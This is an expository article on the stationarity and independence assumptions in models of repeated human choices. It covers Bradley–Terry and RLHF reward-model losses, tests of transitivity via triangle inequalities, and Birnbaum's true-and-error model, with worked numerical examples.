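# Stationarity and i.i.d. assumptions when modelling human preferences from repeated choices

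## What the assumptions say and where they enter a model

A preference model is a statistical model used to infer what a person wants from their choices. Psychologists, economists and machine-learning researchers all fit such models to records of repeated choices, and they all face the difficulty that people often answer the same question differently the second time. For example, a woman might choose a 50% chance of $100 over a 58% chance of $92 on Monday, then choose the 58% chance of $92 when offered the same two gambles on Thursday.

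She may have made a mistake, such as misreading a number or pressing the wrong button. She may be close to indifferent, in which case her choice can vary from one occasion to the next, as Marklund and Van Roy (2024) note in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. She may have changed her mind and now care more about the odds than she did on Monday. Or her first answer may have affected her second, because she remembers taking the long shot and wants a change. Birnbaum and Wan (2020), in *MARTER*, use these same gambles to ask how much of the variation comes from true changes of preference and how much from random error.

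Disagreement of this kind is common even within one sitting. *Disability weights for environmental noise-related health states*, a European survey, showed each participant one pair of health states twice, as the 2nd and 13th comparisons. Participants chose the same state both times with probability 0.78 when the two states appeared in the same order, and 0.73 when the order changed. The 0.78 could arise if every participant picked their preferred state about 87% of the time, or if 56% of participants always chose the same state and the other 44% chose at random with equal probability.

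Most methods do not distinguish between such cases. The analyst assumes that a person's answers to a question are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning each is drawn separately from the same unchanging distribution, like repeated tosses of one biased coin.

### Three properties inside one assumption

Let $X_t$ be the person's answer to "A or B?" on occasion $t$, and let $p_t$ be the choice probability, the probability that this person picks A over B on that occasion. Stationarity is the property that the choice probability does not change over time:

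$$p_t = p \quad \text{for every } t.$$

(In the theory of discounting the word has another meaning, namely that a preference between two dated payoffs survives when both move later by the same interval, so that someone who is impatient between today and tomorrow is just as impatient between 365 and 366 days from now, to borrow the dates that Chase and Prasad (2018) use in *Learning Time Dependent Choice*.)

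The second property is independence of earlier answers to the same question. Knowing what the person said before does not help to predict what the person says now:

$$P(X_t = A \mid X_1, \dots, X_{t-1}) = P(X_t = A).$$

The third concerns answers to other questions. Add a gamble C, a 66% chance of $84, and ask the person to compare all three in pairs. Independence then requires

$$P(A \text{ over } B \mid \text{answers to } B\text{–}C \text{ and } C\text{–}A) = P(A \text{ over } B).$$

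Birnbaum and Wan call this response independence. Psychometricians, who build tests of abilities and attitudes, call the product rule that goes with it "local independence", as *To be objective in Experimental Phenomenology* explains.

None of the three assumptions follows from the other two. A person whose probability of choosing A falls on a fixed course from 0.9 in January to 0.5 in June, with each choice drawn independently, violates only stationarity. Someone who tosses a coin the first time they meet the question and repeats that answer ever after has a choice probability of 0.5 on every occasion, so stationarity holds, but the first answer predicts all the rest. A third person wakes each day in a bold or a cautious mood, with equal probability and independently of other days, and answers each of the three questions once a day. This person ranks the gambles A, B, C when bold and C,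 B, A when cautious. Every choice probability is 0.5 on every day, and yesterday's answer to A–B doesn't help predict today's, but today's answer to A–B determines today's answer to B–C.

### From a record of choices to a product

The probability of any record of $N$ answers is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_N) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} P(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}).$$

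This holds for any process whatever. Independence, applied to the whole record at once, deletes everything to the right of the bar. Stationarity then lets a single number $p_q$ stand for question $q$ on all $n_q$ occasions when the person answers it. If the person takes the first option $k_q$ times, what remains is

$$P(\text{record}) = \prod_{q} p_q^{\,k_q} (1-p_q)^{\,n_q-k_q}.$$

Under the i.i.d. assumption, the likelihood depends only on how many times each option was chosen, not on the order of the answers or which ones were given together. These counts therefore contain all the information in the record about the choice probabilities. For example, AAAAABBBBB looks like a changed mind and ABABABABAB looks like a taste for variety, but the model gives both sequences probability $p^5(1-p)^5$, where $p$ is the probability of choosing A.

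The i.i.d. assumption greatly reduces the number of probabilities to estimate. In Birnbaum and Wan's design, a person answers the three questions about gambles A, B and C twice in a session. A response pattern is the combination of a person's answers to several questions within one session, so this design allows 64 patterns. With no assumptions, an analyst has 63 free probabilities to estimate. Under i.i.d. there are three, and the probability that the person picks A over B, B over C and C over A both times is $p(AB)^2\,p(BC)^2\,p(CA)^2$. An analyst can always compute the choice proportions from the pattern proportions, but the reverse is generally impossible without the i.i.d. assumption.

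Some theories of choice need independence and stationarity to account for behaviour, while others do not. *The Role of Independence and Stationarity in Probabilistic Models of Binary Choice* (2017) also considers their role in statistical inference, including inference about theories that do not require them.

### The Bradley–Terry model and the sum over comparisons

So far each question has its own probability, with no connection between them. The usual way to connect them is the Bradley–Terry model. Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to the history that Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) give in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*. Each option $i$ has a utility $u_i$, and the log-odds of choosing $i$ over $j$ equal the difference between the two utilities:

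$$\log \frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = u_i - u_j, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_i-u_j)}}.$$

A utility gap of zero between two options gives a choice probability of 0.5, and a gap of 1.1 gives about 0.75. The probabilities depend only on the gaps, so adding the same constant to every utility doesn't change them.

To fit the model, an analyst looks for the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. If $c_{ij}$ is the number of times that $i$ won against $j$, the quantity to maximise is the log-likelihood

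$$\ell(u) = \sum_{i<j} \left[ c_{ij} \log p_{ij} + c_{ji} \log p_{ji} \right].$$

Independence enters the model when the logarithm of the record's probability is written as a sum with one term per comparison. This is possible only because each comparison contributes its own factor to the probability, whatever the other answers were. Hamilton and colleagues explicitly state the condition that comparisons are independent given the strengths of the items.

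The Bradley–Terry model reduces the data further, because its fitted utilities depend only on how many times each pair was compared and how many times each option won in total. Reversing every answer in a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) changes none of these counts, so the fitted utilities stay the same.

As far as Wilcox (*Conditional Independence in a Binary Choice Experiment*, 2024) knows, laboratory experimenters building a likelihood "universally" assume that the choices in a sequence are independent, given the subject and the pair on offer. The subject's choice probability is then a function $h(\text{pair})$. Without this assumption, it would have to be $g(\text{pair} \mid \text{all previous choices})$, which has many more parameters to estimate.

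The same sum appears in the training of AI systems. A reward model is a model trained on human comparisons to score the outputs of an AI system, and developers use its scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to steer a language model towards outputs that people prefer. Each comparison consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. Training minimises

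$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \log \sigma\!\left( r(x_k, y_k^+) - r(x_k, y_k^-) \right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

This is the negative Bradley–Terry log-likelihood divided by $N$, with a neural network $r$ in place of a table of utilities. The formula has no subscript for the annotator or the date, and no term for the annotator's earlier answers. Writing the formula this way therefore assumes stationarity, both kinds of independence, and a single $r$ shared by all annotators.

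*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists independence across pairs, which it describes as "no annotator effects", among the Bradley–Terry assumptions and says that these assumptions are often violated in practice. *Preference-Based Dynamic Ranking Structure Recognition* (2025) defends independence as a standard simplification that is roughly right when comparisons come from different individuals or different times, and notes that RLHF algorithms that assume it perform well. Their performance is a reasonable argument for using the method but weak evidence that comparisons are independent, because a fitted score can rank outputs well even if the answers used to fit it are correlated.

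In at least one well-known case, the correlation caused overfitting. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the team split each ranking into pairs, which gave six pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. These pairs cannot be independent, because a ranking of four responses without ties can produce only 24 of the 64 possible outcomes of six separate comparisons. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that when the team shuffled all the pairs into one data set, a single pass over it made the reward model overfit. The team fixed this by putting all the pairs from a prompt into the same training step and averaging over them. The averaging also stops prompts with more responses from dominating the loss, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025)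 explains. The fix changes how heavily each prompt counts and when its pairs enter training, but the loss within a prompt is still a sum over pairs.

### Independent for each person, dependent in the pool

Whether answers are independent depends on what one already knows. Let half the people in a population choose A with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1, and let every person's answers be i.i.d. An analyst who pools everybody finds A in half of all answers. If the pooled answers were independent too, two answers from one person would both be A with probability $0.5^2 = 0.25$. The actual figure is

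$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.9)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.1)^2 = 0.405 + 0.005 = 0.41.$$

After one A, the chance that the same person's next answer is also A is $0.41/0.5 = 0.82$. The first answer is informative because it suggests which half of the population the person belongs to, not because it affects the second answer.

Statisticians describe such answers as conditionally independent, given the person, and marginally dependent, meaning dependent when one does not know who is answering. The source of the dependence here is heterogeneity, that is, lasting differences in preference between people. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, draws the line in the same place: comparisons are independent if a different person makes each one, and probably not if one person makes several. A common remedy gives each person $s$ a personal deviation from the average utility, $u_{si} = u_i + U_{si}$,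 and assumes independence only once those deviations are fixed. In the example, the probability of one person's particular sequence with $k$ As in $n$ answers becomes

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, 0.9^{k}\, 0.1^{\,n-k} + \tfrac{1}{2}\, 0.1^{k}\, 0.9^{\,n-k}.$$

Within each half, the likelihood is still a product over answers, but the overall log-likelihood now has one term per person instead of one per answer. Applied researchers routinely use models of this kind. *Harnessing discrete choice experiments to elicit preferred configurations of trustworthy AI*, a study of crop advisors who each made five choices, fitted a mixed logit model, which lets preferences vary between respondents and so allows one respondent's choices to be correlated.

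A data set with one answer per person hides all of this, because the pooled rate is 0.5 whether the population is evenly split or everyone is indifferent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a more general result: when annotators differ, pairwise comparisons alone do not identify the distribution of their preferences, and rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Asking each person the same question several times helps only partly. Two answers per person reveal the average choice probability and its spread across the population, but not the full shape of the distribution. The surplus of repeated answers also does not prove that people differed to begin with. Gelastopoulos, Sage and van de Rijt (2025) prove in *Reinforcement generates systematic differences without heterogeneity* that a process in which past choices shift the probability of later ones can generate exactly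 the same data.

The same arithmetic applies if the two halves are halves of one person's weeks rather than different people, so two answers from the same week agree 82% of the time. The true-and-error model has this structure, because it assumes that a person's preferences stay fixed within a block of trials and that only independent errors make the responses differ. The term "conditional independence" is therefore unclear unless the condition is specified. Here it means independence given the person and that person's current preferences.

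### Random questions and random answers

Learning theory makes its own i.i.d. assumption, about the questions. In Chase and Prasad's set-up, an analyst sees which plan a person chooses from each of several pairs of payment plans, drawn independently from an unknown distribution. The guarantee is that, with enough examples, the analyst's estimate of the person's preferences will very probably be wrong about only a small share of new pairs from the same distribution. A fixed preference relation determines each choice, so the person always chooses the same plan from a given pair, and repeating a question gives the analyst no new information.

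In laboratory experiments, the experimenter often writes the questions by hand and plans their order, so the questions are not a random sample. The analyst instead treats the responses as random, and the direct way to measure a question's choice probability is to repeat the question.

Reward-model training usually leans on both assumptions. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, start from i.i.d. triples of prompt, preferred response and rejected response. They separate how often a pair comes up for comparison from the probability of each answer once it does. Apart from constants, the expected Bradley–Terry loss is then

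$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{questions}} \left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\text{true choice probability} \,\|\, \text{model's choice probability}\big) \right],$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures the mismatch between two distributions and is zero when they coincide. The distribution of questions supplies only the weights. If some score function reproduces all the true choice probabilities, then with unlimited data the weights do not matter, provided that every pair of interest comes up at all. If no score function does, the best fit is a compromise, and a different mix of questions can produce a different compromise from people whose preferences are exactly the same.

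A reward model can go wrong after training if users send prompts unlike those in the training data, even if everyone would still answer any given question the same way. It can also go wrong if the prompts stay the same but people judge the responses differently than they did a year earlier. Only the second is a failure of stationarity, and collecting a broader set of prompts at the outset would not prevent it.

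## The view that repeated choices are independent draws from a fixed distribution

Researchers who defend the i.i.d. assumption argue that an experimenter can make it nearly true by controlling what people remember and how much they learn during a study. They rarely claim that it is exactly true. The assumption allows them to use a model with few parameters and tests with known error rates. The most developed example comes from research on transitivity, the property that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

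In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky showed people the same pairs of gambles 20 times each. Their answers varied, so he counted a person as preferring A to B if they chose A at least half the time. By that rule some people preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and Tversky concluded that individuals can be intransitive. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that someone whose preferences are transitive at every moment can produce the same majorities.

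In one example, a student repeatedly asks his adviser to choose between two of three meeting places: the alumni center (A), the business library (B) and the coffee shop (C). She always picks the nearer one, and she teaches in a different building each day. From nearest to furthest, the order is A, B, C on Mondays, B, C, A on Wednesdays and C, A, B on Fridays. After the student has offered each pair 30 times, she has picked A over B 20 times, B over C 20 times and C over A 20 times. These totals form a cycle only because they combine choices from different days.

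### A distribution over rankings

The linear order model generalises the adviser. On each occasion the person has some ranking of all the options, without ties, and chooses whichever option on offer ranks higher. The ranking can differ from one occasion to the next. The choice probability is the total probability of the rankings that put the chosen option above the other:

$$P(xy) = \sum_{\text{rankings with } x \text{ above } y} P(\text{ranking}).$$

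Here $P(xy)$ is the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$. The model has no error term, so a person's answers vary only because the rankings vary. It allows any probability distribution over the rankings.

It still rules some behaviour out. Take a single ranking and let $I(AB)$ be 1 if A ranks above B and 0 otherwise. Then

$$I(AB) + I(BC) - I(AC) \le 1.$$

If at most one of the first two terms is 1, the left side obviously cannot exceed 1. If both are 1, A ranks above B and B above C, so A must rank above C, and the left side is $1+1-1=1$. Since the inequality holds for every ranking, it also holds for an average over rankings, and the average of $I(AB)$ is just the choice probability $P(AB)$. This gives the triangle inequality:

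$$P(AB) + P(BC) - P(AC) \le 1.$$

The adviser's choices give $\tfrac23 + \tfrac23 - \tfrac13 = 1$, the most the model allows. Regenwetter and colleagues contrast her with a second adviser, who picks A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time. His majority choices are transitive, but $0.9+0.9-0.7=1.1$, so no distribution over rankings can produce those probabilities. To fit the model, he would have to choose A over C at least 80% of the time.

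With three options, the triangle inequalities exclude only a third of all possible combinations of choice probabilities, so it isn't very impressive when someone's choices satisfy them. With five options, there are 20 inequalities, and about 5% of combinations satisfy all of them. With up to five options, satisfying the inequalities is also sufficient for choice probabilities to come from some distribution over rankings.

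### Designing for independence

To test the inequalities, Regenwetter and colleagues recruited 18 undergraduates at the University of Illinois. Each faced three sets of five gambles. The first set adjusted Tversky's gambles for inflation, ranging from a 7/24 chance of $28 to an 11/24 chance of $22.40. In the second, every gamble had an expected value of $8.80, which makes the trade-off between odds and prize harder. The third offered gift certificates for prizes such as about 40 movie rentals or 15 sandwiches. At the end, each participant played one of their chosen gambles for real.

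After 18 practice trials, each participant made 800 choices. Of these, 600 came from three sets of gambles. The five gambles in each set make ten pairs, and each pair appeared 20 times. The other 200 choices were distractors, which combined similar prizes with randomly drawn odds. Trials rotated through the three sets, with one distractor in every four trials. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) calculate in *Reply* that at least 24 trials separated two showings of the same pair, and at least eight separated two showings of the same gamble. The computer also randomised which gamble appeared on the left. Some distractors had one clearly better option, which discouraged people from choosing at random.

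All this makes it hard for participants to remember an earlier answer and repeat it, or to switch for variety. It supports the assumption of independence well but stationarity less so, because a person can still settle into the task or tire of it over 800 choices. Tversky had spread 400 choices over five weekly sessions. A single session leaves less time for tastes to change but more opportunity for fatigue. Cha and colleagues found that the resulting choices passed one test of i.i.d. sampling, but the psychologist Michael Birnbaum used other tests and concluded that the choices were not i.i.d.

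The spacing also has a statistical purpose. One run through all ten pairs can produce $2^{10}=1{,}024$ response patterns, so a model of whole patterns has 1,023 free probabilities. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2010), in *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, point out that distractors between complete runs can justify treating the runs as independent, but this does not reduce the number of free probabilities. Distractors between all the individual comparisons can justify treating every comparison as independent, so the model needs only ten choice probabilities. Collecting 20 observations for each pair takes 200 choices from one person. Collecting an average of 20 for each pattern would take 204,800 choices, or more than 280 hours at five seconds per choice.

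Parsimony also favours a stationary model over one in which past choices change later ones. The latter can imitate a stationary model, but Gelastopoulos and colleagues note that its noise then has to shrink at a very specific rate.

### The test and its results

The test compares the raw choice proportions with the best-fitting choice probabilities that satisfy all 20 inequalities. The statistic $G^2$ is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods. If the proportions satisfy every inequality, $G^2=0$ and the model fits perfectly.

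When the observed choice proportions fall outside the permitted region, the best-fitting permitted probabilities lie on its edge, and the usual chi-squared table gives the wrong p-value. If a person's true choice probabilities lie on one flat face of the region, well away from its corners, sampling error puts about half of all data sets inside the region, where $G^2=0$, and half outside, where $G^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. One of Tversky's participants broke a single inequality, with $G^2=0.71$. A chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom exceeds 0.71 about 40% of the time, so the p-value is half that, 0.20. Where several faces meet, the reference distribution is a weighted mixture of chi-squared distributions, and Davis-Stober published a method for finding the weights in 2009.

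Eighteen participants each chose from three sets of gambles, giving 54 data sets. The choice proportions satisfied every inequality in 36 of them, according to the paper's table of results (its discussion of statistical power gives the number as 23). The other 18 violated at least one inequality, but only two violations were significant at the 5% level. If the model were true for everyone, 54 such tests would produce at most 2.7 false rejections on average. Regenwetter and colleagues conclude that chance could explain the violations and that the choices are consistent with transitive preferences.

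That conclusion is reasonable for the group but probably not for every participant. Both significant violations came from the same person, one in each set of cash gambles, with p-values of about 0.01 or less. Two such results from one person would be unlikely if the model and the i.i.d. assumption both held for that person.

A test that hardly ever rejects could also produce this result, so Regenwetter and colleagues checked its power. They drew 1,000 sets of choice probabilities at random from outside the permitted region and simulated 20 answers per pair from each. The test rejected the model in 76.6% of cases, and none of the 1,000 simulated data sets fell inside the region, which makes it hard to dismiss the 36 perfect fits as luck. But the 76.6% is an average over random violations, many of them large, so the test would reject much less often for a person who breaks an inequality only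 slightly.

Older human data show similar results. Tversky had screened 18 volunteers and kept the eight who seemed most prone to intransitivity. Six of the eight had choice proportions outside the region, but only one significantly so. In another study, with many repetitions per person, none of the five participants violated the model significantly. In a study of gray jays, however, four of 12 birds did. Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed 107 data sets that pool answers from many people and found four significant violations, but they put little weight on these. Some of the original studies had no distractors, and some let participants go back and change earlier answers, so the design gave no reason to expect independence.

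### Why drift need not break the inequalities

An obvious objection is that a person's choice probabilities may have changed over 800 trials. Cha and colleagues reply that the triangle inequalities do not require stationarity in the first place. The inequalities contain no term for time, and they survive averaging. Let $P_t(AB)$ be the probability of choosing A over B on occasion $t$, and suppose the inequality holds on every occasion from 1 to $T$. Then

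$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[P_t(AB)+P_t(BC)-P_t(AC)\big] \le 1,$$

because an average of numbers that are at most 1 is itself at most 1. In geometric terms the permitted choice probabilities form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. A person whose rankings drift, or jump from one day to the next, still has average choice probabilities that satisfy the inequalities. The adviser is such a person. Her probability of choosing A over B is 1 on Monday and 0 on Wednesday.

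Many other models lack this property. Tversky's majority rule holds for the adviser on each day but fails for the three days together. The Bradley–Terry model also lacks the property. Suppose that in one month a person chooses A over B with probability 0.9, B over C with probability 0.5 and A over C with probability 0.9, and that the first two probabilities swap the next month. The model fits each month exactly. The averages over both months are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9, which the model can't fit because it requires the third to be about 0.84 when the first two are 0.7.

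The argument requires the average for each pair to cover the same stretch of time. If the student offered A or B only on Mondays, B or C only on Wednesdays and A or C only on Fridays, his adviser would choose A every Monday, B every Wednesday and C every Friday. The left side of the inequality would then be $1+1-0=2$, the largest value it can have, even though each of her choices followed a transitive ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing the pairs within each set in random order, so no pair was concentrated early or late except by chance.

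The argument also works in only one direction. If the averages break an inequality, the person must have broken it at some point, however much they drifted. But if the averages satisfy it, the person may still have broken it early on, with later choices offsetting the violation. A mixture of intransitive preferences can also satisfy the inequalities. Birnbaum had raised the possibility that the averages hide early violations, and Cha and colleagues checked it by dropping the first four showings of every pair and retesting. The same participant violated the model in both cash sets, one more participant now violated it in the first cash set, and the remaining fits hardly changed. This is decent evidence against a short warm-up period, but little evidence against a change halfway through the session. Cha and colleagues also chose to drop four showings after looking at the data of the one participant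 Birnbaum had singled out.

The p-values still require the i.i.d. assumption. In 2013, Cha and colleagues knew of no test of the triangle inequalities that worked without it.

Dependence between answers is a more serious threat to this method than drift. Suppose a person chooses A with an average probability of 0.5 over 20 showings of a pair. Under i.i.d. sampling, the number of times they choose A has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{20 \times 0.5 \times 0.5} \approx 2.2$. If the probability is instead 0.9 for ten showings and 0.1 for the other ten, and the answers are still independent, the standard deviation drops to about 1.3. The count then varies less than the test assumes, so false rejections are less likely. But if the first answer is a coin toss and the other 19 repeat it, the count is either 0 or 20 and the standard deviation is 10. The test would then treat a single observation as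 20, so it makes sense that the design concentrates on memory.

### Train first, then test

The gamble experiment used only a short practice period. Another way to make stationarity plausible is to give people longer to learn and analyse only their later choices. Ortega and Stocker (2016) did this in *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time*. They explicitly assumed that subjects settled over 90 training trials on preferences that depended only on the puzzle in front of them, that these preferences did not change significantly over the next 285 test trials, and that choices on the same puzzle with the same time limit were i.i.d.

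Their 30 subjects, recruited online, solved visual puzzles. Each puzzle showed six patches of black and white circles, and the subject had to colour three central circles so that every patch matched them in at least one place. One of the eight possible answers was correct. Subjects trained on four puzzles, with ten seconds for each trial. Test trials lasted 1.25, 2.5 or 5 seconds, and subjects did not know in advance how long they would have. Each block of 19 test trials included one showing of a fifth puzzle that had not appeared in training.

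The model describes a person who wants a good answer but has limited capacity to find it. Let $U_x(y)$ be the utility of answer $y$ to puzzle $x$, and let $P(y)$ be a prior, meaning the probabilities with which the person would choose each answer without considering the puzzle. The person's choice probabilities $Q(y)$ maximise

$$\sum_y Q(y)\,U_x(y) \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_y Q(y)\log\frac{Q(y)}{P(y)}.$$

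The first term is expected utility. The second is a penalty for moving away from the prior, and a larger $\beta$ makes the penalty smaller. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities constrained to add up to 1, gives

$$P(y \mid x) \propto P(y)\,\exp\{\beta\, U_x(y)\}.$$

When $\beta$ is close to zero, the person chooses roughly according to the prior. When $\beta$ is very large, they almost always choose the answer with the highest utility. If there are only two possible answers, the prior is flat, and $\beta=1$, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

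Ortega and Stocker fitted a separate model to each subject, with one set of utilities per puzzle and one $\beta$ per time limit. They estimated the prior from how often the subject gave each answer across all test trials. Doubling every utility and halving every $\beta$ leaves the choice probabilities unchanged, so they fixed the scale by setting $\beta$ to 1 at a reference duration.

The mean Kullback–Leibler divergence between observed and fitted choice probabilities was 0.0347 bits, compared with 0.0498 bits for a softmax model, which is the same formula without the prior. The estimated $\beta$ rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the time limit. The correct answer had the highest utility in the four trained puzzles, but in the untrained puzzle the utilities were fairly similar across answers and varied between subjects.

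The comparison supports including a prior, but neither figure is evidence that choices were i.i.d. during the test, because both models ignore the order of the trials.

### If subjects had kept learning

If subjects were still improving during the 285 test trials, the estimated prior would be an average over the test, and it could change even if people's guessing habits stayed the same. For example, suppose one answer is correct on 30% of trials, and a subject who doesn't know the solution guesses evenly among all eight answers. If the subject knows the solution half the time, they give this answer on $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.125 \approx 21\%$ of trials. If they know it 90% of the time, the figure is 28%. If these rates hold in the first and second halves of the test, the pooled figure is about 25%. An analyst would see a growing preference for that answer, although the subject's guesses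 remain uniform.

The utilities and $\beta$ would shift too. A simpler case has two possible answers and a flat prior. The correct answer has a utility advantage of 1 in the first half of the test, and learning doubles that advantage to 2 in the second half. The true $\beta$ is 1 on short trials and 3 on long ones.

| | First half | Second half | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short trials: probability correct | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
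| Short trials: log-odds | 1 | 2 | 1.42 |
| Long trials: probability correct | 0.953 | 0.998 | 0.975 |
| Long trials: log-odds | 3 | 6 | 3.67 |

The analyst sets $\beta$ to 1 on short trials and so estimates a utility advantage of 1.42, which was not the subject's advantage in either half. The estimate of $\beta$ on long trials is $3.67/1.42$, or about 2.6 instead of 3. Both estimates are wrong, but they fit the pooled data with zero error. The data would also be identical if the utility advantage had stayed at 1 and the subject had become faster, doubling $\beta$ at every time limit.

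In this example, learning makes $\beta$ appear to grow more slowly with time than it does. Ortega and Stocker report diminishing returns to extra time, partly because their estimated $\beta$ grows less than proportionally with time. Continued learning could explain some of that pattern. In their experiment several puzzles shared each $\beta$, so learning some puzzles faster than others would usually leave some misfit, but an analyst could not distinguish that misfit from the effects of other flaws in the model.

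Subjects may have kept learning during the test. They had ten seconds per puzzle in training but at most five in the test, so they had to get used to the shorter limits as they went. Anyone who failed more than six trials in a block also had to repeat it, which gave weaker subjects extra practice. On the other hand, the flat utilities for the untrained puzzle suggest that subjects learned little about it from one showing per block, even though it was a colour-inverted version of the most common training puzzle. A more direct check would be to fit the early and late test blocks separately, because under the stated assumption the two sets of estimates should differ only by sampling error.

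## The view that preferences hold within a block and errors are independent

In the linear order model nobody makes mistakes, because every answer follows the ranking that the person has at that moment. Michael Birnbaum assumes instead that people often misread a gamble, forget what they decided or press the wrong key, while their preferences stay the same for some time. In his true-and-error model, a person has one set of true preferences throughout a block of trials, and answers depart from them only through random errors that are independent of each other. The true preferences may differ between blocks or between people. The answers usually aren't independent, because all the answers in a block depend on the same preferences.

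The idea goes back to Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, who in 1971 compared people's choices between lotteries with their bids for the same lotteries. They wanted a clear null hypothesis about how often the two would disagree through error alone. *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable* (Birnbaum, 2013) describes the models that followed. Conlisk in 1989, and Harless and Camerer in 1994, gave every question the same error rate, although some questions are surely harder than others. Sopher and Gigliotti let the rates differ in 1993, but their model had more unknowns than the data could determine. From 2004 Birnbaum avoided this problem by asking each question twice in the same block.

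### One question asked twice

Suppose a block has about 50 trials, and the question "A or B?" comes up twice among them, with many other questions in between. Let $p$ now stand for the probability that the person truly prefers B in a given block, and let $e$ be the probability of an error on this question, which the model takes to be less than one half. There are two ways to answer B both times. Either the person truly prefers B and makes no error, or the person truly prefers A and errs twice:

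$$P(BB) = p(1-e)^2 + (1-p)e^2.$$

To answer A first and B second, the person must make exactly one error, whichever option they truly prefer:

$$P(AB) = p\,e(1-e) + (1-p)(1-e)\,e = e(1-e).$$

Within a block, choosing A then B and choosing B then A each have probability $e(1-e)$, where $e$ is the error rate. The total probability of a reversal is therefore $2e(1-e)$, which depends only on $e$.

Birnbaum's example has $p = 0.63$ and $e = 0.11$. The person chooses B on any one showing with probability $0.63 \times 0.89 + 0.37 \times 0.11 \approx 0.60$. If the two answers in a block were independent, both would be B in $0.6^2 = 36\%$ of blocks, but under the model both are B in 50%.

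| Percentage of blocks | A, A | A, B | B, A | B, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True-and-error model | 30 | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| Independent answers | 16 | 24 | 24 | 36 |

The gap of 14 percentage points between 50% and 36% is the covariance of the two answers, which works out in general as

$$P(BB) - P(B)^2 = p(1-p)(1-2e)^2.$$

It disappears if $p$ is 0 or 1, which means the person has the same true preference in every block. Otherwise the answers are dependent, even though the errors are independent.

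An analyst can run the calculation backwards. If $R$ is the share of blocks with a reversal, then

$$e = \frac{1-\sqrt{1-2R}}{2}, \qquad p = \frac{P(B)-e}{1-2e}.$$

With reversals in 20% of blocks and B chosen 60% of the time, these formulas give $e \approx 0.11$ and $p \approx 0.63$. Asking the question only once per block would reveal B's 60% share, but that is not enough to estimate $e$ and $p$ separately.

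Separating preferences from errors matters most when one option is plainly better. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, considers a choice between a gamble that pays $95 or $12 with equal probability and one that pays $84 or $10 with equal probability. If people reverse their answers 18% of the time, the error rate is 10%, so about 10% of answers should favour the worse gamble even if nobody truly prefers it. A model without errors in which everyone always ranks the better gamble higher allows no such answers, so an analyst with enough data would have to reject it.

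### What could count against the model

Two answers per block give four frequencies, of which three are free, and the model has two parameters, so one degree of freedom is left for a test. One of Birnbaum's invented data sets has 8 blocks with A both times, 32 with A then B, 12 with B then A and 48 with B both times. The two answers are independent, since the person picks B in 60% of first showings and 80% of second showings, and $0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.48$. The true-and-error model requires the two kinds of reversal to be equally common, so it fails the test, with a chi-square of 9.66 against a 1% critical value of 6.63.

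This test can detect a shift towards one option between the first showing and the second, but it cannot detect positively correlated errors. If the two kinds of reversal are equally common, and the person repeats answers at least as often as independence predicts, some values of $p$ and $e$ will reproduce the table exactly.

For example, suppose a man always prefers B and makes an error on 20% of first showings. On the second showing, he remembers and repeats his first answer half the time, and otherwise answers afresh with the same error rate. He will choose A then B in 8% of blocks, B then A in 8%, A both times in 12% and B both times in 72%. The model fits these frequencies exactly, with $e \approx 0.09$ and $p \approx 0.86$. An analyst using the model would wrongly conclude that he prefers A in about 14% of blocks.

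Several questions per block make a much better test. With three questions, each asked twice, there are eight possible sets of true preferences and 64 possible response patterns. If $p_j$ is the probability of true pattern $j$, $e_k$ is the error rate on question $k$, and $m_{jk}$ counts how many of the two answers to question $k$ depart from pattern $j$, then

$$P(\text{response pattern}) = \sum_{j=1}^{8} p_j \prod_{k=1}^{3} e_k^{\,m_{jk}}(1-e_k)^{2-m_{jk}}.$$

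The eight pattern probabilities must add up to 1, so the model has ten free parameters for 63 free frequencies, which leaves 53 degrees of freedom.

Correlated errors can be detected under this model. In another of Birnbaum's invented data sets, covering 100 blocks, the first three answers form one of two exactly opposite patterns in 76 blocks, but the person repeats that pattern on the second showing in only ten of the 76. So little repetition implies high error rates. But independent errors at high rates would scatter the answers over the other six patterns, which together account for only 24 blocks. One pattern could change to its opposite this often only if the person made errors on all three questions together, which the model rules out. After Birnbaum merges the 64 frequencies into 16, the model's chi-square is 84.8 with five degrees of freedom.

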